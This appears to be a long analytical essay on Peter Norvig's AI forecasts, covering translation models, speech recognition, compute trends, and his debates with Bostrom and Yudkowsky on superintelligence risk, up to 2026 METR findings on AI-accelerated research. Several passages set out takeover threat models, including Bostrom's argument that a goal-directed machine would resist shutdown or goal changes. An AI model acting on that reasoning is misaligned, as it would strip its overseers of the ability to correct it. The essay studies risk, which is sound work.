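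Supervised networks then dominated computer vision for most of the decade. Researchers also kept building larger unsupervised networks, and *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015) describes one similar to Google's, with more than 15 billion weights, on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The form of unsupervised learning that Norvig had picked did not last, but learning without labels had its great success several years later, in language. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text, so the right answer is already in the text and nobody has to label it.

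### Speech recognition

Norvig also told the audience that neural networks had cut Google's speech recognition errors by 37 per cent. The source of this figure is unclear. Later Google slides list a reduction in word errors of "more than 30%", citing posts on the company's research blog from August 2012 and August 2015. That reduction is consistent with Norvig's figure but does not confirm it.

*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, a review published in November 2012 by Hinton and researchers from Google, Microsoft and IBM, reports a smaller gain. On Google's voice input, the old method got 16.0 per cent of words wrong and a neural network 12.3 per cent, a reduction of 23 per cent, even though the old system had much more training data. On YouTube videos, where speech is harder to make out, the error rate fell only from 52.3 to 47.6 per cent. Norvig may have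 been referring to a newer system or a different test. Neural networks clearly reduced errors, and they soon replaced the older method throughout the industry.

### How the translation system worked

Google Translate did not yet use neural networks in this way. Norvig described it as a combination of three models that all learned from examples. The design follows *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003), and Franz Och later led Google's translation work.

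Suppose the system has to translate a German sentence f. It looks for the English sentence e that is most probable given f. By Bayes' rule, that is the e with the highest value of P(f | e) × P(e). The advantage of splitting the problem is that P(e), the probability of the English sentence on its own, requires only English text, and there is far more of that than of translated text. Splitting the sentence into phrases gives the formula:

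best e = argmax P(e) × Πᵢ φ(fᵢ | eᵢ) × d(aᵢ − bᵢ₋₁)

"Argmax" means the e that makes the product largest, and Π multiplies together the terms for all the phrases.

- **P(e)** is the target-language model, which gives a high probability to fluent English and a low one to word salad.
- **φ(fᵢ | eᵢ)** is the translation model, the probability that the English phrase eᵢ corresponds to the German phrase fᵢ. The system estimates it by counting how often the two match in texts that people have already translated.
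- **d** is the distortion model, which usually penalises changes of order. The German source of the current English phrase starts at position aᵢ, and the source of the previous English phrase ended at position bᵢ₋₁. If the phrases keep their order, the difference is zero.

Koehn and colleagues add a factor that adjusts the length of the output, which the example below leaves out.

A lesson from an online AI course, with subtitles on Amara, uses a German sentence about flying to a conference in Canada. It ends with the phrases "nach Kanada" and "zur Konferenz", literally "to Canada" and "to the conference". Taken alone, "nach Kanada" runs from position 0 to 2 and "zur Konferenz" from 2 to 4. Keeping the German order involves no distortion. To produce "to the conference in Canada", the system has to jump forward 2 positions to start with the second phrase, then back 4, from the end of the sentence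 to the beginning. If each position costs a factor of 0.8, the penalty is 0.8⁶, or about 0.26. The other probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, with the language model's in billionths:

| English candidate | Translation | Distortion | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to Canada to the conference | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| to the conference in Canada | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.26 | 30 | 0.79 |

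The translation and distortion models both score the first candidate higher, but the language model scores the second so much higher that the second has the better overall score. The calculation doesn't use grammar or the meaning of "conference". A real system must also choose where to divide the sentence, and it must search through an enormous number of candidates.

Translation even became worse when Koehn and colleagues allowed only phrases that formed grammatical units, because the restriction removed more than 80 per cent of the phrase pairs. One discarded pair matched "es gibt", which literally means "it gives", with its correct translation, "there is", because neither phrase is a grammatical unit.

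### From a straight line to a plateau

In an interview apparently given at the 2007 Summit and reposted on the blog page *2 Day Workshop on Rule Based Expert Systems*, Norvig said that the performance of Google's Chinese-to-English translation "goes up linearly" as the company adds examples. He expected it to level off at some point, but it had not yet done so. In 2012 he told the Summit that models using words alone had reached a plateau.

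The two remarks conflict less than they appear to. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Thorsten Brants and other Google researchers measured how translation quality depended on the amount of text in the language model. Each doubling of the text added roughly the same amount to the score, about half a point out of 100 for the most suitable text and less for general web pages. The scores form a straight line only on a graph where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the text. Going from one billion words to two billion helps about as much as going from one trillion to two trillion. A team that keeps doubling its data will eventually run out of text, and its progress will seem to stop.

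In 2016 Google began to replace the three models with a single neural network, which read the whole source sentence and produced the translation piece by piece. Human judges found that this reduced errors by an average of 60 per cent on a set of simple sentences. The new system also learned from words (and fragments of words) alone, although in 2012 it would have been natural to conclude that translation needed grammar or meaning as well. The plateau was a limit of the phrase-based method, and Norvig's diagnosis was too broad if he meant it to cover every way of learning from words.

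### Software against hardware

Norvig forecast that software would matter more than hardware over the next five to ten years. That period ended in 2022, and whether he was right depends on what counts as hardware.

If it means chip speed per dollar, he was right. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated how much computation it took to match the Toronto network's ImageNet score in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). By 2019, better methods had reduced that amount 44-fold. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made computation about 11 times cheaper.

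If the forecast refers to the total computation that developers used, Norvig was wrong by a wide margin. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation behind the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. Even at the lower rate, seven years of growth would multiply it by about 16,000. Most of this growth came from companies buying many more chips and running them for longer, which someone thinking about Moore's law in 2012 could easily have overlooked. The forecast also leaves out data, to which Norvig usually gave most of the credit. Notes on an earlier lecture, *theorizing from data by peter norvig video lecture*, record his advice that the way to make progress in AI is to have more data.

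More recent estimates fit better with what Norvig said. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so that a given level of ability needs only a sixth as much computation a year later. This is faster than the growth in computation that Epoch AI found. It is also much faster than the 44-fold gain on ImageNet, which is 1.7-fold a year, but the ImageNet figure covers a single task, so the comparison does not prove that software progress has sped up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the dominant source of growth in model capabilities in recent years.

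Kaplan nevertheless called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms largely by training models and comparing the results, so a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas. Some of the progress attributed to software in these estimates therefore also depends on hardware.

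## Norvig on whether superintelligence was a danger

Norvig's Summit talks were mostly about progress. He said more about danger in the interview where he also discussed Google's translation work. In it he explains why "I'm here" at the Summit. The blog nlplovesmt reposted the interview on 4 August 2008, and the only Summit he had spoken at by then was in September 2007, so it very probably dates from that weekend.

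### Two signs of a coming Singularity

When the interviewer asked whether the Singularity was near, Norvig compared the question to watching a seismograph for an earthquake. He saw no signals yet but added that earthquakes sometimes come as a surprise.

Norvig would look for two signs. The theoretical sign was whether researchers were almost ready to build something that could do "the whole job". In 2007 they had no consensus on how to build a machine that would keep improving itself indefinitely. The practical sign was what machines could already do and how fast that was changing. Machines were doing more and more, but not in a way that suggested anything imminent. He didn't accept Kurzweil's shortcut of counting transistors, because having a certain number of transistors doesn't make a chip equivalent to a certain number of neurons.

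Norvig still thought scientists should prepare. He said that whatever probability or date one gave the Singularity, "you have got to start thinking about it now". Preparing early fits the seismograph comparison better than waiting for a signal, since nobody has time to prepare for a surprise earthquake.

Norvig expected a soft takeoff, with Google continuing to improve exponentially, by the same percentage every year. A user who gets six good search results out of ten is happy, while the engineers worry about the other four and fix them.

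Yudkowsky argued against this kind of reasoning in the 2008 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky later published as a book. He thought that a machine improving its own design would probably either stall or race ahead, and that steady growth would require a lucky balance between the two. A simple equation shows why:

dI/dt = c · Iᵖ

Here I is the machine's ability at AI research, c is a constant, and p measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Suppose ability starts at 1 and initially grows by 10 per cent a year. If p is 1, the growth rate stays the same, as Norvig expected, and ability is 2.7 times as high after ten years. If p is 0.5, the growth rate keeps falling, and ability is 2.25 times as high after ten years. If p is 2, the equation gives an infinite value after ten years, which in practice means that growth continues until something stops it, such as a shortage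 of chips.

Google's record could not establish the value of p, because its engineers did not get smarter each time they fixed a search result. Yudkowsky couldn't measure p either. Research problems tend to get harder as a field advances, which lowers p, and a stall would be consistent with Norvig's view.

### Proving that a program is friendly

The interviewer also asked whether Friendly AI was possible. Norvig answered by describing his experience at NASA, where a software crash could kill a crew. Engineers there tested their programs and also proved mathematically that some programs had certain properties. His example was a proof that a program never deadlocks.

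A deadlock occurs when several processes wait for one another and none can continue. For example, process A has locked a printer and needs a file, while process B has locked the file and needs the printer. One way to prevent this is to number all the resources and make every process request them in ascending order. A process then waits only for a resource with a higher number than any it holds. In a deadlock, A waits for something B holds, B waits for something C holds, and so on back to A. The numbers would have to rise all the way around the circle and end up where they started, which is impossible.

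The proof works because a deadlock is easy to define exactly. Norvig thought that if someone could define "friendly", the same technology might prove that a program would never be unfriendly, but friendliness is much harder to define.

Yudkowsky had made much the same point with his example of the ancient Greeks, so he and Norvig agreed about what made the problem difficult. Even with a definition of unfriendliness, a proof would need an accurate model of the world, because unfriendliness depends on what the program does to people, while a deadlock is a state of the program itself. Engineers can miss even a well-defined fault. In May 1999, when Norvig was at Ames, NASA's Remote Agent software deadlocked while controlling the Deep Space 1 probe, in code that the verification team had not checked. Today's language models are even harder to verify, because their behaviour depends on billions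 of learned weights instead of written rules.

### The textbook and a conversation in 2012

The third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* treats the danger more seriously than the interview does. Russell and Norvig list six possible harms from AI, from unemployment to the end of the human race, and then ask whether AI is riskier than ordinary software. They see three sources of risk:

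- The system may misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening. People make this mistake too.
- Its designers may give it the wrong goal. A machine told to minimise human suffering might decide to kill everyone, since people always find ways to suffer.
- It may learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended.

Russell and Norvig argue that a fixed set of values will not solve the problem, because a powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine that can revise its values might reason that it may kill people, since people kill insects for having primitive brains and human brains are primitive compared with its own. They conclude that even a program meant only to play chess needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

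Russell and Norvig are more sceptical about an intelligence explosion. They point out that every other technology has followed an S-shaped curve, in which exponential growth eventually tapers off. They wrote the chapter together, so it is unclear how much of this was Norvig's own view. Russell later became one of the best-known advocates of research on controlling advanced AI, but Norvig did not.

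There is a little evidence of what Norvig thought privately. Someone who spoke to him at the 2012 Summit later wrote in an online comment that he seemed to think good outcomes from AGI "could indeed be pretty hard" to get, but that AGI was probably a few centuries away. The commenter added "IIRC" ("if I recall correctly"), so this is a hazy memory of one conversation, and it is hard to reconcile with the joke Goertzel heard in 2007 about human-level intelligence arriving in 2030. If the memory is accurate, it explains how Norvig could take the problem seriously without treating it as urgent.

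Another Google researcher sounded more worried. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks, whom he calls Google's lead AGI developer, as telling AI developers that they "really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says".

### Is intelligence a "monolithic superpower"?

Norvig (2015) made his fullest case against alarm in *Ask Not Can Machines Think*, an essay for the website Edge. He agreed with pessimists that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely, but pointed out that the same is true of other large, complex systems. The internal combustion engine, for example, served people well but also brought pollution, conflict over oil and a million deaths a year.

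He then considered three features that might make AI different. The first was adaptability. A spelling program that learns new words is more useful, but it can make new and less predictable mistakes. The second was autonomy, which he compared to replacing traffic policemen with traffic lights. The lights cause some errors that a person would have avoided, and society accepts them. A rapid spread of autonomous systems could put many people out of work within years, where earlier revolutions had taken generations. Such unemployment was his most serious concern about AI. In the 2007 interview, he had predicted that advanced AI would make everyone richer while widening the gap between rich and poor.

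The third feature was universality, the idea behind Good's intelligence explosion. Norvig thought Good "fetishizes 'intelligence' as a monolithic superpower". The smartest people are not always the most successful, and governments do not always adopt the wisest policies. He had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure a machine thinking a thousand times faster would not have found one either.

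He took that machine from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had appeared the year before. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky seems to have replied to the essay, but both had already published answers to its main points.

Bostrom objects to the comparison with engines because an engine has no goals. A capable machine with almost any goal has reason to prevent people from switching it off or changing the goal, because either would make success less likely. People can redesign a car after it causes harm, and the car won't resist. Norvig's own example of the US Constitution illustrates the problem. He wrote that its framers made an error by permitting slavery, and that over 600,000 people died in correcting it. So many died because people who benefited from slavery fought to keep it. If they had been far stronger than their opponents, they would probably have won.

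As for the smartest people not being the most successful, Yudkowsky had argued in a 2008 book chapter that comparisons among people cover too narrow a range, because all people have human brains. The gap between people and chimpanzees is better evidence of what a large difference in intelligence can do. People control the future of chimpanzees even though they cannot solve every problem.

The Middle East example has a similar weakness. A thousand times Norvig's hour is about six months of full-time work, and many experts have spent far longer on the problem without solving it. He is probably right that speed alone would not help. But a machine could be dangerous if it were much better than people at some things that bring power, such as making money or breaking into computers, even if it could not make peace between people with conflicting interests.

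Norvig's last argument came from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For some problems, he wrote, no amount of cleverness can make up for too little computing power. If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps for n items, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. He had raised the same possibility in the 2007 interview, where he said nobody knew whether general intelligence was a solvable problem.

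Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers this type of argument, though not Norvig's essay in particular. The argument leaves out the possibility of using more resources and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Complexity theory also usually describes how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case, but an approximate answer is often good enough. The time needed to find the best move in chess provably grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever the method. Computers still beat the world champion because they only have to find better moves than a person does.

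Limits on computation apply to people as well, so they are weak evidence about how large a machine's advantage over people could be. Human-level intelligence cannot be intractable, since a brain achieves it on about 20 watts. Norvig's argument refutes the idea that enough intelligence can solve any problem, but the case for worrying about superintelligence does not depend on that idea.

### Had AGI already arrived?

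In October 2023 Norvig, by then at Stanford, seemed to reverse his position completely when he and Agüera y Arcas published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, which argued that models such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. The paper compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could in principle run any program. Earlier AI systems did one job each, while the new models could handle almost any topic, many kinds of task, dozens of languages and several media, and could learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in a prompt.

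A week later, Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true. Much of the disagreement was about what "AGI" means. *Position* (2023), a paper on levels of AGI that Legg wrote with colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how many things a system can do from how well it does them. It rates ChatGPT as only "emerging" AGI, roughly at the level of an unskilled person. In 2007 Norvig himself had preferred a stricter test, borrowed from the entrepreneur Barney Pell, which a computer would pass if it could get most of the jobs that a high school graduate gets. No model in 2023 could do that. Others have since claimed that AGI has arrived, citing stronger models, including four academics at the University of California San Diego in a comment for *Nature*, as Johnson reports.

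The essay says little about superintelligence, which it calls "a whole other project". But it casts doubt on the fear that superintelligent abilities could emerge suddenly, using an argument by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo about how researchers score tests. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it solves about 3 per cent of the sums. At 90 per cent per digit, it solves 59 per cent. The score seems to jump even though the skill rose steadily, and a test that gave credit for each digit would show no jump.

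That is a good reason to distrust graphs with sudden jumps, but it is less reassuring about danger. Many real tasks give no partial credit. A program that gets only four of the five steps of a computer break-in right does not get in. Steady progress in skill can therefore still suddenly change what a system can do to people.

In Digital Disruption's *AGI Is Here*, an interview from about 2025, Norvig said that the progress of the previous few years was "certainly unanticipated by me". As a graduate student he had expected grammar to be the manageable part of language and thinking to be the hard part, and he was surprised that training a fairly blank network on billions of words worked. He no longer found AGI a useful term, and thought that if today's chatbots had appeared overnight in 1990, everyone would have agreed that AGI had arrived.

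His worries had changed less. He named misinformation, inequality and how quickly people might lose one job after another. As in 2007, he was concerned that technology lets ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He also worried that a chatbot might one day help somebody design a pathogen. He expected bad things to happen but thought the good would outweigh them. He favoured independent certification as a safeguard, and had joined an AI safety board at Underwriters Laboratories, the organisation whose stickers once persuaded the public that electric appliances were safe.

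Norvig rejected a hard takeoff in which a single team's model doubled in a week, then in a day, then in an hour. He cited as evidence that the leading groups had stayed roughly level with one another. But this shows only that no company has pulled ahead, and all of them could still speed up together.

### The two signs in 2026

Norvig's theoretical sign has changed a great deal since 2007. A system that does AI research is now a concrete candidate for a machine that improves itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far this has gone at one company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was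 responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A doubling of speed is also consistent with p in the equation above being either more or less than 1. AI could double the pace of research only once, or each gain could lead to a larger one.

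Forecasters disagree about which will happen. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 there will be an AI that companies would rather have than all their human researchers. In a debate hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50 per cent and Ege Erdil at about 20 per cent. Even Erdil's estimate is very far from "a few centuries away".

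*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended the measurements to much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's earlier results showed the horizon doubling about every four months, and the update found that growth was still exponential for some abilities.

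The trend seems solid even if the exact horizon lengths are not. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. However, errors in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, but the recent growth is all above 30 minutes, so this does not explain it away.

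A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work, because most of them have answers that a computer can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's data with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's.

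The weakness also matters for Norvig's theoretical sign, because a machine that improves itself must decide what to work on and judge the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.
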